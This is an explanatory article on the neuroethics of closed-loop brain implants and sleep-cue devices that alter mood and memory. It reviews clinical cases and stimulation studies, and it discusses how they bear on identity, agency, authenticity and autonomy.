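# Identity, agency and authenticity when AI devices change emotions and memories

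## What is being asked when a device changes how someone feels or remembers?

Some devices now read signals from a person's brain or body and respond with electrical pulses, sounds, vibrations, altered images or conversation that change how the person feels or what they remember. Some are medical treatments, and many are still experiments. Philosophers discuss them mainly in neuroethics, the study of moral questions about brain science and its tools. The main questions are whether the person is still the same, whether she is the one acting, and whether the new feelings are hers.

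One such device is an implant for depression. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression had begun in childhood and had not responded to drugs or electroconvulsive therapy. Surgeons placed two leads in her brain. One picked up electrical activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Whenever a certain rhythm there grew strong enough, the device sent six seconds of current through the other lead, up to 300 times a day. She could not feel the pulses, and her depression lifted. In principle, an implant like this can act on a low mood before the person notices it.

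The other case, an earbud that plays a sound during sleep to weaken a bad memory, combines two existing pieces of work. *An In-Ear Sleep Modulation SoC Featuring a CNN-LSTM Accelerator* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip for an earpiece that detects deep sleep from electrical activity in the ear canal, then plays 50-millisecond bursts of noise in time with the brain's slow waves. The noise isn't linked to any particular memory. *Targeted memory reactivation during sleep improves emotional memory modulation following imagery rescripting* (Recher, Rohde and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that used a headband to play sounds that were. Each of 80 healthy volunteers relived a painful social memory, such as bullying or a rejection, and then re-imagined it with their present-day self stepping in to help. Half of them then slept at home while the headband played words from the new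 version, such as "hug" and "calm". Their memories later lost a little more vividness and distress than the other half's. The volunteers still knew what had happened to them, so "weaken" here means only that the memory became less vivid and distressing.

### Four questions in one complaint

"I don't recognize myself anymore," one patient reported after deep brain stimulation (DBS), which delivers electrical pulses through electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Goddard shows in *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the “Lens of Agency”* that different authors have taken the same few remarks by Parkinson's patients as signs of a threat to identity, agency, autonomy or authenticity. The patient's remark fits all four, so it helps to distinguish them.

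The first question is about numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual at two times. A court considers this when it asks whether the woman in the dock is the woman who signed the cheque. She can be the same woman even if her name, politics and temper have changed since then. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) points out that we assume this kind of sameness when we hold people responsible for what they did last year, and when we feel special concern for our own future. Theories differ on whether numerical identity consists in the survival of a living human animal or in links of memory, intention and belief. On either theory, a person who lost it would have stopped existing.

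Narrative identity is the self-understanding a person builds by linking their experiences into a life story. It concerns who someone is, assuming they are still the same individual. For example, a man who has always thought of himself as a patient father may start shouting at his children a month after surgery. He does not doubt that he is the man who had the operation, but he cannot fit his life before and after it into one story. Change alone does not break a life story, since people can include divorce, conversion or emigration in theirs. Devices that act on memory bear directly on narrative identity because life stories are made of memories.

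These devices also raise the question of who is acting. Agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons and intentions. The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who acts, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who presses a disconnected "close door" button just as the lift doors happen to shut feels that she shut them. Someone who drives home along a familiar road while thinking about dinner steers for his own reasons but hardly feels that he is doing so. People can also be wrong about why they acted. Someone who confabulates gives a false explanation of their own feeling, act or memory but, unlike a liar, believes it.

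Some philosophers doubt that agency belongs to one person at a time. On their view, called relational agency, people often act with the support of others, and perhaps of devices. If a friend talks someone through a panic so that she can board a plane, boarding it is still her own action.

The last question is whether the feeling or the choice is the person's own, which can be a question about authenticity or about autonomy. A feeling, trait or choice is authentic if it truly belongs to or expresses the person. Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. The two overlap, and Goddard notes that accounts of autonomy usually require both competence, meaning the ability to run one's own life, and some form of authenticity in one's motives. But a person can seem to have one without the other. Someone may decide freely, with full information, to take a drug and then find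 that the cheerfulness it produces strikes her as fake. Her autonomy seems intact, but the authenticity of the feeling is doubtful. Autonomy is what seems doubtful when a widow feels genuine grief because a manipulative relative put on her dead husband's favourite song to keep her from going out. A related legal idea is mental integrity, a proposed or recognised right against serious interference with one's mind without consent.

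### One phone call, several answers

Anna, an invented patient with the same implant, has had severe depression for years. One afternoon the device picks up the rhythm it is set to detect and sends its pulses. Her mood rises, and she rings a brother she has not spoken to in three years.

Anna is plainly the same individual she was that morning, since a few seconds of current left her body and nearly all her memories and beliefs as they were. Her life story may hold together too, if she tells it as the year she got treatment and got her family back. She made the call for her own reasons, and it felt like her doing. The lift in mood just before it was not her doing, and she did not notice it. She might hesitate to say whether the warmth she felt towards her brother was hers. Two of her friends could disagree about this, one holding that the affection had been there all along under the illness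 and the other that a machine put it there. Her autonomy looks safer than her authenticity, since she chose the implant after her doctors explained it and she still wants it.

If the clinic had turned up the current last week without telling her, she would still be the same woman, tell the same story, and feel that the call was her own act. But her claim to be governing her own life would be weaker, and she would also have a complaint about her mental integrity.

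Or suppose the clinic did nothing wrong, but Anna puts down the phone baffled, because she had broken with her brother for good reasons and still believes in them. In this version, the call doesn't fit her story about herself. If someone asks why she rang and she sincerely says that his birthday was coming up, though she hadn't thought of the date at all, she is confabulating.

The literature does not keep these words so separate. Pugh gives the example of an interview study by Sanneke de Haan and colleagues, who grant that personality, self and personal identity may differ technically but use the terms interchangeably. This is sensible when listening to patients, who are not drawing philosophical distinctions when they describe their lives, but it means that two papers on "identity" may be about different things. Reviewers also divide the subject differently. *Dimensions of the Threat to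 the Self Posed by Deep Brain Stimulation* divides it into personal identity, authenticity and autonomy. Agency needs its own category once a device can make adjustments that neither the patient nor a doctor chose individually.

### Through the tissue or through the senses

A device can affect a feeling or a memory by stimulating the nervous system directly with electricity, magnetism or ultrasound. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) sorts these methods by how far they go into the body. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) needs surgery and can hit a target to within millimetres. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil outside the head to create small currents in the brain beneath it, and other machines pass weak currents through the scalp. Neither of these methods needs surgery, but their precision is closer to centimetres. Spinal cord stimulation, used mostly for chronic pain,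 falls somewhere in between.

A device can instead use a sensory cue, which is a sound, vibration, smell, image or message meant to change a feeling or memory through the ordinary senses. The headband's words are an example of a technique called targeted memory reactivation. *Concurrent Presentation of Memory-Related Odours and Sounds Nullified Sleep Reactivation Benefits* (Subramanian, Zelano and colleagues, 2026) defines the technique as unobtrusively presenting stimuli from earlier learning during sleep to reactivate the memories. The effect of such a cue depends on what the sleeper has learned to connect with it, so "hug" would have no special effect on someone who never did the exercise. The bursts of noise from Xu and colleagues' earpiece need no learned connection, and their effect depends on timing.

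The border between the two routes is not entirely clear. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) defines neuromodulation as any treatment that alters nervous system function, which taken literally would include a song prescribed to help someone sleep. A useful way to separate the routes is by whether the signal arrives through the ear, eye, nose or skin, as a cue does but a pulse does not.

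People may not notice a device's cues, and they can sometimes feel its pulses. Only about a third of Recher and colleagues' volunteers who had words played to them remembered hearing any, and the depressed patient could feel her stimulation when the researchers doubled the current.

A device may help its user get what she already wanted and also shape how she perceives, feels and acts. This shaping is called technological mediation. For example, someone might buy an earbud to sleep better and soon be checking its score each morning to find out whether she feels tired. The device has then changed how she experiences tiredness.

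### Fixed settings and feedback

Ordinary DBS for Parkinson's disease is open-loop, meaning the device delivers settings a clinician has fixed, regardless of the patient's state. A closed-loop device, which engineers also call "adaptive" or "responsive", measures a signal and adjusts its own output. The difference is roughly like that between a heater on a timer and one with a thermostat.

The thermostat needs a biomarker, a measurable signal used to infer a state such as low mood. This could be the strength of one brain rhythm. In Parkinson's disease, the usual biomarker is a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, the strength of this rhythm tracks how badly the patient moves. Heart rate and the electrical conductance of the skin can also serve as biomarkers.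 A biomarker is always an indirect measure, so Anna's implant can detect only a rhythm that has tended to accompany her sadness.

The same hardware can often run in either closed-loop or open-loop mode. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial for major depression in which patients with one type of implant receive closed-loop stimulation in one phase and fixed, intermittent open-loop stimulation in another. The terms therefore describe how a device is running, and a patient could switch between them without a second operation.

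### Where AI comes in

Lu and Miao break a closed-loop device into four steps: sensing a signal, decoding it, deciding what to do, and stimulating. A closed loop does not need AI for any of these steps, since a thermostat is a closed loop too. When a device does use AI, it is most often for decoding, which means inferring a state from signals. Xu and colleagues' chip runs a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and it detected 98.3% of the deep sleep in a public set of sleep recordings. Decoding can also concern the content of a memory. *Could sleep engineering be used to combat PTSD and depression?* reports a classifier that uses brain activity after a cue to identify whether the memory being recalled is negative or neutral.

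AI can also choose when and how to intervene, though simple rules often do this instead. Recher and colleagues' headband played a word only when the signal met several conditions for the right kind of sleep, and it adjusted the volume if the sleeper showed signs of stirring. More complex controllers adjust their output continuously as the signal changes.

A system can also learn from results by comparing what followed an intervention with the intended effect and revising its own rule. In the depression case, the researchers did this themselves. They counted how often the device detected its target rhythm and capped the daily number of bursts so that evening stimulation would not disturb the patient's sleep. If a system found such a cap itself and kept adjusting it, it would be changing her treatment without anyone having chosen the changes.

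Finally, AI can generate content, such as a comforting message, an altered photograph or one side of a conversation. This is the main role studied in research on everyday software, and it has little to do with electrodes. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on how people interact with computers, defines AI by what it does for a user, which includes generating content, holding a dialogue, predicting or classifying, and recommending or personalising. This definition is broad enough to include some chatbots that follow a script and learn nothing.

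Many of the devices in this field contain no learning system. Conventional DBS has none, and neither does the equipment Subramanian and colleagues used on napping volunteers, an odour mask and a pair of loudspeakers controlled by a computer. For the depression implant, machine-learning models searched ten days of recordings for a signal that marked the patient's worse hours, but the implant itself only checks whether that signal has crossed a set threshold. If a fixed pulse can leave someone unsure whether a feeling is hers, then that doubt does not come from AI. Whatever an algorithm adds must be something else, perhaps how often the output changes or how hard those changes are to explain.

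## How does a brain implant detect a mood and change it?

Researchers have not found an electrical signal that marks depression in every brain. The team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) that first treated depression with a closed-loop implant therefore had to find a signal that marked it in their patient, a 36-year-old woman, and a place in her brain where electrical stimulation helped her. Only then could they connect the two, so that the signal would trigger the stimulation. Scangos and colleagues published her case in 2021.

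### Finding a signal and a place to stimulate

Surgeons first placed ten temporary electrodes in five areas on both sides of her brain. During the ten days the electrodes were in place, she rated her symptoms hundreds of times. The researchers had her recall events from her life, watch films and use social media so that her mood would vary enough to study.

About five times a day, she rested for 15 minutes while the electrodes recorded, then rated how she felt. One program sorted her ratings into a worse state and a better state. Another searched 35 of the recordings for the brain activity that best separated the two states, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two groups a case belongs to. The researchers fitted the model to 80% of the data, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times. The best marker was gamma power in the amygdala, which is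 the strength of electrical activity above about 30 cycles per second. On its own, it identified her state correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance if the two states were equally common.

The researchers also passed current between different pairs of contacts and asked her how she felt, mixing in sham tests with no current. Stimulation worked best in the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area involved in reward. Current between one pair of contacts there improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 tests.

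A closed loop also needs the current to lower the signal that triggers it, or the device will keep stimulating after the patient feels better. The researchers could check this in just five tests. Gamma power fell only in the two where her symptoms improved, which is the expected pattern but very little data.

### From a threshold to a burst of current

Surgeons took out the temporary electrodes and later implanted the NeuroPace RNS System, a device that US regulators had already approved for epilepsy. For two and a half months it recorded without stimulating while the researchers tuned the detector. They set it to count a detection when gamma power in the amygdala rises above a fixed level (0.8% of the device's full scale) within a two-second window.

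The device made about 468 detections on an average day, too many for each to mark a slide into depression. A single detection is therefore weak evidence about mood, but the number of detections in ten minutes did track hers. In 18 test recordings, that number predicted whether she was in her worse or better state 87% of the time. The device sends a burst after each detection instead of waiting for a ten-minute count, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how often a burst came at the right moment.

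Each burst lasted six seconds at a current of 1 milliamp. The researchers had tried bursts of up to 36 seconds, looking for a setting that helped her without her feeling it start, so it wouldn't interrupt what she was doing. At 2 milliamps, she could feel the stimulation, and in some tests it helped her less than at 1 milliamp.

The daily limit of 300 bursts allowed 30 minutes of current in total and reset at seven each morning. She reached it on 81% of days, at about 7:40 in the evening on average, which works out to roughly one burst every two and a half minutes until then. After that, however she felt, she got no more bursts until morning.

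Her score on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, a standard measure of depression, was 33 before the researchers switched on the stimulation. It fell to 14 after twelve days and was below 10, which counts as remission, after several months. On a shorter scale, her score dropped from 12 to 1 by the first morning. This was unusually fast, since DBS for depression can take months to help.

### When the detector picks up ordinary sadness

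The programs learned to separate this patient's worse hours from her better ones. They couldn't learn to distinguish depression from ordinary sadness, because nobody labelled her low hours as one or the other. A sad film could have produced some of the low ratings. The signal also rose with her anxiety, so it wasn't specific to sadness.

Suppose that Anna, the invented patient with the same implant, loses her father. If grief raises the gamma power in her amygdala, the implant will respond exactly as it does to her depression, without assessing whether she needs help. Grief could plausibly have this effect, since Scangos and colleagues cite earlier research that links bursts of fast amygdala activity to people's emotional states. Anna would not feel the stimulation, and she might just find the funeral easier than she had expected. She might be glad of that, because someone who has been severely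 depressed for years has good reason to fear a relapse after a death in the family.

A larger share of such a detector's alarms can also be false as the patient recovers. If it is right 77% of the time in both Anna's worse state and her better one, and she spends half her time in each, then 77% of its alarms are correct. If the treatment works and she is in the worse state only a tenth of the time, then out of 100 checks the detector will correctly flag about 8 of the 10 bad moments and wrongly flag about 21 of the 90 good ones. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms are now false, although it is still right 77% of the time in each state.

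Something similar may have happened to the real patient. Her ratings improved from the first morning, but her device detected its signal at least 300 times on four days out of five. Most of those detections may have been false alarms, or the bursts may have cut off each dip before she could feel it. The published numbers fit both explanations.

A false alarm may not matter much when the patient feels well. In the early tests, stimulation sometimes failed to improve the patient's mood, and Scangos and colleagues list mild initial symptoms as one reason, so there may have been little for the current to change. A false alarm matters more when Anna is grieving, because she has sadness for the current to relieve. The daily limit of 300 bursts protects her somewhat, but perhaps less than it seems to. If she already reaches it on most days, a day of grief would mainly bring the bursts earlier.

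Some researchers are looking for a signal that follows the course of the illness more closely. *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* notes that clinicians lack a brain-based marker to separate passing changes in mood from situations that need treatment. The researchers stimulated and recorded from the subcallosal cingulate, another area involved in mood. In recordings from six patients, they used an AI method that shows which features drive its answers to find a signal that tracked each patient's recovery. The signal is meant to help clinicians decide when to adjust the stimulation settings. It might be less affected by one sad afternoon, but six patients are too few to establish whether it could distinguish months of grief from a relapse.

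### What happens with a control group?

The UCSF patient probably did not get better by chance. Scangos and colleagues report that only about 3.5% of people with depression this resistant reach remission within a year under usual treatment. But hope, surgery and months of close attention can also affect how someone feels. The patient did not know where the current was going or how strong it was, but the clinicians sometimes did. Scangos and colleagues say they did not set out to test whether the treatment works in general.

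A sham-controlled trial deals with this by implanting electrodes in every patient and leaving the current off in some. Two such trials tested open-loop DBS for depression, with poor results. Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarise both in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. The first had 29 patients and targeted the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, the same area where stimulation helped the UCSF patient. With the current on, 20% of patients (about three people) responded, compared with 14% (about two) with it off. A response usually means a patient's depression score falls by at least half. The second trial had 90 patients and targeted the subcallosal cingulate, with 20% responding to real stimulation and 17% to sham. The researchers stopped it halfway because an interim analysis suggested that continuing would be futile.

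These results make the success rates in uncontrolled studies hard to interpret. In *Cingulate dynamics*, ten patients received stimulation in the subcallosal cingulate, the area targeted in the failed 90-patient trial. After 24 weeks, 90% had responded and 70% were in remission. Better electrode placement or more careful adjustment could explain part of the difference between the two studies, and so could patients and clinicians knowing that the current was on.

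Scangos and colleagues, who support personalised stimulation, reasonably suspect that the controlled trials failed because they stimulated the same place in everyone, when different patients may have trouble in different circuits. Krystal and colleagues add that standard DBS takes so long to work that clinicians can't practically try several sites and doses to see which helps. If so, an average effect close to zero could hide a few people who benefit a great deal.

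Some evidence supports them. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a review, describes a randomised trial by Bergfeld and colleagues in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression Informed by Intracranial Recordings* reports on another single patient, whose doctors used recordings from inside the brain to work out the stimulation settings. That patient went into remission during a double-blind phase, when neither the patient nor the assessors should know which treatment is running. This is better evidence than an unblinded case, but it still comes from one person.

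UCSF's trial should eventually provide more evidence. *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) described a plan to treat 12 patients over five years. The *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports that, with four patients enrolled, the researchers could repeatedly produce an immediate improvement and sustain it with intermittent closed-loop stimulation, but it gives no scores. Krystal and colleagues list six participants, also without individual results. In September 2026, Lu and Miao still rated the evidence for closed-loop treatment of depression as coming from one patient.

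Closed-loop psychiatric implants are rare. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a literature review, found only five qualifying studies, with one to five patients each. Four of the studies dealt with obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or binge eating.

The most useful part of the UCSF trial may be its comparison of closed-loop stimulation with intermittent bursts on a fixed timer. The first patient reached her daily limit of stimulation so often that a timer might have given her almost the same amount of current. If patients do equally well on a timer, the current is helping them and detecting their moods adds little.

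### Two newer trials in China

In November 2025, researchers from the UK and China published a trial of DBS in 26 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. They stimulated the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward, and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which helps regulate stress and fear. The University of Cambridge's *Deep brain stimulation successful for one in two patients* reports that 13 of the 26 improved significantly and nine of those reached remission. Everyone knew the stimulation was on, so the double-blind randomised trial that the researchers also ran will be a much better guide to how much the stimulation itself helps.

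The trial also found that patients with less theta activity, a slower rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second, in the bed nucleus before surgery tended to improve more over the following year in depression and anxiety, but not in loss of pleasure. This could help clinicians choose whom to operate on. Theta also rose and fell with how anxious patients felt from day to day, and stimulation reduced it as their symptoms eased, so it might work as the trigger in a closed loop too. Valerie Voon, one of the researchers, suggests turning the stimulation up when theta is high, because the person is anxious, and down when it is low. But as with Anna's grief, a patient may have good reason to feel anxious, for example while waiting for biopsy results.

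A year later, on 24 November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou unveiled a closed-loop system called DeepAxtiv. It has three parts, according to the team's account in 崔 (2026), *浙大发布用脑机接口治疗难治性抑郁症实现关键性突破*. iTarget selects each patient's stimulation site from more than ten brain areas linked to depression, iSense turns brain activity into a running measure of symptoms, and iAdapt adjusts the stimulation. All six patients in the first trial responded, and five reached remission. The effects appeared within one to eight weeks.

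The method resembles UCSF's. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) describes a 30-year-old woman who had been depressed for about eight years. Surgeons tested nine regions on each side of her brain with temporary electrodes and implanted the permanent stimulator about two months later. She improved within a week and stayed fairly stable for more than 40 weeks. Her symptoms changed markedly when the team switched the stimulation off, and they eased when it came back on.

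That switch-off test is the best evidence so far that the current itself was helping, as Inside BCI points out. But it involved one patient, and there is no report of blinding. If she knew the current was off, she might have felt worse for that reason alone. The trial had no control group, the team has not published a paper on it, and its leader founded the company that plans to sell the system.

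The team compares its results with international averages for DBS in depression, where 54% of patients respond and 41% reach remission. That response rate is far higher than the 20% who responded to real stimulation in each of the two sham-controlled trials, so the averages probably include many uncontrolled studies. All six of the team's patients responded, which is still encouraging, especially if the effect comes within weeks. But this result can't show how much of the improvement came from iTarget, iSense or iAdapt, or whether the current caused any of it. Zhang Hongjian, a medical-device researcher quoted in *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* (邹, 2026), recommends testing what each part contributes. The company plans to begin trials for regulatory approval in 2027.

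### How much machine learning do these implants contain?

In the UCSF case, machine learning only sorted the patient's ratings and picked out the signal. People chose nearly everything else, including where the current went, how strong it was, how long each burst lasted, what level of gamma counted as a detection and when the daily count restarted. Scangos and colleagues think her brain's signals might change over the years, which could make the detector less accurate until someone retuned it.

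The treatment in the Shanghai trial was even less automated. Its researchers used theta activity to study who improved, and they suggest that a future device could respond to it.

DeepAxtiv seems to go furthest. According to 崔, iAdapt predicts how a patient's brain will respond to different settings, then works backwards to find the settings most likely to produce the response the team wants. *Predictive neuromodulation of cingulo-frontal neural dynamics in major depressive disorder* had already tested a similar predictive system for depression, but only in a computer simulation.

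The accounts of DeepAxtiv do not make clear whether iAdapt changes a patient's settings by itself while she is at home or recommends changes for a clinician to approve. The first would give software far more control over her treatment than the UCSF device did. With the second, a clinician would still choose each new setting, and the patient could ask why.

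## Do people recognise feelings and urges caused by stimulation as their own?

Surgeons often keep patients awake while passing small currents through the brain, because patients who can talk help them find the areas needed for speech and movement. Some people with epilepsy also spend days or weeks in hospital with temporary brain electrodes. Both groups have described the effects of stimulation as they happened. They often say that movements caused by the current are not their own. Their reports about wishes and moods are less consistent, and some patients have given reasons for these feelings that were unrelated to the electrode.

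### Movements and the wish to move

Between 1928 and 1947, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues stimulated the brains of more than 400 patients. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* explains that Penfield was looking for the spot that triggered the odd sensation a patient had before each seizure, and that he stimulated a lot of healthy brain in the process. When the current moved a patient's hand, the patient typically denied moving it and said Penfield had. One patient described the movement the way people describe a twitch, saying "those fingers and my thumb gave a jump".

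Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce the wish to move. In *Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans* (2009), Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues stimulated seven patients during awake surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left made them want to move their lips or talk. Penfield wrote in *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972) that the mind seems to direct the brain in voluntary activity, which might lead one to expect that an electrode could move a hand but not produce the wish to move it.

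*Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) reports that the patients used words like "will", "desire" and "wanting to" without prompting. With a stronger current, they believed they had actually moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" one of them asked. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward, made patients move, but they firmly denied it. One man bent his wrist, fingers and elbow, and told the surgeons he had felt nothing.

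An urge caused by stimulation can also feel foreign. Yong contrasts these patients with those in a 1991 study by Itzhak Fried, who stimulated the supplementary motor area, a region involved in actions people start themselves. Fried's patients felt a strong urge to move that seemed to go beyond their own will. So where the current goes seems to affect whether a person wants to move or feels driven to.

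### Laughter, despair and determination

The most famous case of laughter caused by stimulation is that of AK, a teenage girl with epilepsy, described in *Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998). Current in her left frontal lobe, just in front of the supplementary motor area, made her laugh and feel amused. Fried asked her each time what was funny. According to *The secrets of mirth control* in The Independent, she named whatever she was looking at, even if it was the wall. When she was looking at the medical team, she said, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

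She may have been only partly wrong about why she laughed, although her sincere but false explanation looks like confabulation. If the current made the people around her seem funny, she accurately described how they seemed to her and was mistaken only about what made them seem that way.

*Cingulum stimulation enhances positive affect and anxiolysis to facilitate awake craniotomy* (Bijanki, Manns and Inman, 2019) makes this more plausible. The researchers stimulated the cingulum bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that connects several areas involved in emotion, in three people with epilepsy. The first, a 23-year-old woman, rated photographs of faces during real and sham stimulation. When the current was strong enough for her to feel an effect, she rated all the faces as happier. Stimulation that changes how someone sees faces in photographs could probably also make a group of surgeons look comical.

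The same woman described her smile and her happiness differently. At 1 milliamp she said she was smiling because she "can't help it". At 1.5 milliamps she felt "not in control", as she might in a seizure, but also reported "just a feeling of happiness". At 3.5 milliamps she was so happy she wanted to cry. She found the involuntary smiling pleasant. She clearly didn't see the smile as her own, at least at first, but her reported remarks don't show whether she saw the happiness as hers.

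Not everyone comes up with a reason for laughing. Fernández-Baca Vaca, Lüders and colleagues (2011), in *Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation*, describe a 55-year-old woman who laughed all six times they stimulated a spot in her left inferior frontal gyrus, close to an area for speech. She told them "you guys are making me laugh", but couldn't say what was funny, only that it was "as if somebody was joking with me about something". Sugano, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations*, cite other patients who felt joy along with an urge to laugh that they found inexplicable. Inventing reasons, as AK did, is therefore only one way people respond, and nobody can say how common it is because stimulation very rarely produces amusement.

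Despair can come on just as quickly. Schildkrout's *Depression With an Uncommon Cause* retells a case that Bejjani and colleagues published in 1999. A 65-year-old woman had had Parkinson's disease for 30 years and had never been depressed. Ten days after her electrodes were implanted, clinicians were testing the contacts on them to see which best relieved her stiffness. One contact on the left sent current into the substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain involved in movement. Within five seconds she leaned her head to the right, and she was soon crying. "I'm fed up with life, I've had enough," she told them, adding that she was worthless and that everything was useless.

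The clinicians switched off the current, and her despair lifted within 90 seconds. For about five minutes she was slightly euphoric, and she playfully pulled the examiner's tie. They repeated the test twice with her permission and got the same result, but sham stimulation had no effect. Stimulation through an electrode contact two millimetres away relieved her Parkinson's symptoms without affecting her mood.

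While it lasted, she seems to have taken the despair entirely as her own. "I'm crying over myself, of course," she said. She found reasons for it in her life. These are harder to dismiss than the reasons AK found in the room for her laughter, since someone who has had a severe illness for 30 years has plenty to be sad about.

In research published in 2013, Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, in two men with epilepsy, and both had a more complicated feeling. The first felt as if he were heading into a storm and had to get through it. Yong (2013), in *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect*, quotes him calling it "more of a positive thing", an urge to "push harder". The second man worried that something bad was about to happen and felt he had to fight his way through it. Both had these feelings every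 time the current was on and never in sham trials, and stimulation five millimetres away did not produce them.

William Seeley, a neurologist outside the study, told Quanta Magazine for *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (2013) that the men had a sense of "the need to act, the need to endure". But they had nothing specific to endure. The first man described the feeling with a comparison rather than resolving to overcome a real problem in his life, which suggests he noticed that the feeling was not about anything in particular.

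Expectation is a poor explanation for the despair, the happiness or the determination, because sham stimulation did not produce them. But all these patients knew they had electrodes in their brains, so unlike most people, they could have attributed what they felt to stimulation. AK and the woman with Parkinson's still gave other reasons. Someone whose implant sends bursts too weak to feel, like the UCSF patient's, would have even less to alert her that the device was responsible.

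### Why movements are easier to disown than moods

The comparator model is the usual explanation of how people know that they are acting. When someone decides to pick up a cup, her brain sends a command to her muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict how the movement will look and feel. It then compares the prediction with the signals from her arm and eyes. If the two match closely, she feels that she moved her arm, but if they differ a lot, as when somebody knocks her elbow, she feels that something else moved it.

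*Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* (2025) separates this immediate feeling of control from the judgement of agency, which is a person's considered view of whether they caused something. The comparator model is mainly about the feeling. A person can base the judgement on many other kinds of evidence, such as knowing that a surgeon is holding an electrode.

The model explains the experience of Penfield's patients well. Current in the motor cortex moved their hands without the usual preparation, so they had no prediction for the movement to match. The model also partly explains why other patients believed they had moved when they hadn't. A report from the British Psychological Society links that result to the parietal cortex's role in predicting what a movement will feel like. If current alone can trigger that prediction, a person might feel that she has moved while lying still.

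The patients who moved without noticing are harder for the model to explain. They presumably had no prediction of the movement either, so they should have felt their arms being moved, as Penfield's patients did. The model can explain why they felt nothing only with an extra assumption, perhaps that the current also kept signals from the arm out of awareness.

Moods are even harder for the model to explain, because they don't start with a command. Without a command, there is no prediction to compare the feeling with, whether the happiness comes from good news or an electrode. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that people could feel the difference. A smile is a movement, so the model would explain why Bijanki and colleagues' first patient felt so clearly that the smile was involuntary. But feeling that a smile is involuntary is only weak evidence that stimulation caused it, because,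 as Sugano and colleagues note, laughing at a joke is involuntary too.

A defender of the model could say that people do predict their feelings, even though they don't command them. While the current was on, Bijanki and colleagues asked the same woman to think of a sad memory. She remembered her dog dying and knew that the memory was sad, but she noticed that she didn't feel sad about it. She could tell that what she felt differed from what she expected to feel.

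This comparison is different, however, because her expectation came from what she knew about the memory. She could tell from the mismatch that her feeling was surprising, but not that someone else had produced it. People are often surprised by their feelings without suspecting an outside cause, for example when they feel nothing at a funeral. The woman with Parkinson's had good reason to be surprised by her sudden despair, but she still talked about it as her own.

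### Measuring the sense of agency with a clock

Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but their answers may reflect what they think they should have felt. Intentional binding is an indirect alternative. *Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency* (2025) describes it as a measure of how people perceive the connection in time between an action and its consequence.

In a typical test, a person presses a key and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. She watches a fast-moving clock hand and reports where it was when she pressed the key or when she heard the tone. People tend to place the press too late and the tone too early, so the two seem closer together than they were. If her reported times are 190 milliseconds apart, the binding is 60 milliseconds. Researchers usually take stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

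The gap might also shrink because people perceive any two events as closer together in time when they believe that one caused the other, whether or not they feel they did anything on purpose. Binding also doesn't always match what people report. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action* (2026) compared pairs of people acting together with people who had a computer as a partner. Binding reflected the sense of agency only in the human pairs, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use binding to test AI devices.

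Intentional binding would be little use for studying moods, because it needs an action and an effect that a person can time. A researcher could time when Anna, the invented patient, presses the call button and when her brother's phone starts to ring. Strong binding might suggest that she felt she was making the call, but it could not show where her warmth towards him came from.

### When software does part of the work

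A brain–computer interface turns brain signals into actions, such as moving a cursor or a paralysed hand. It lets researchers separate the user's intention, the movement and what she sees, which normally go together.

*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) reports on a man paralysed in all four limbs who is skilled at using an implanted interface. Software decodes the hand movement he intends from activity in his motor cortex, and electrical stimulation of his muscles then moves his hand. Researchers asked him to rate his sense of agency over these movements. They had previously found that activity in his motor cortex after a movement tracked both his ratings and whether the feedback matched his intention, much as the comparator model would suggest. In the newer analysis, they found that his sense of agency also depended partly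 on brain rhythms before the movement, when there was not yet any result to compare with his intention.

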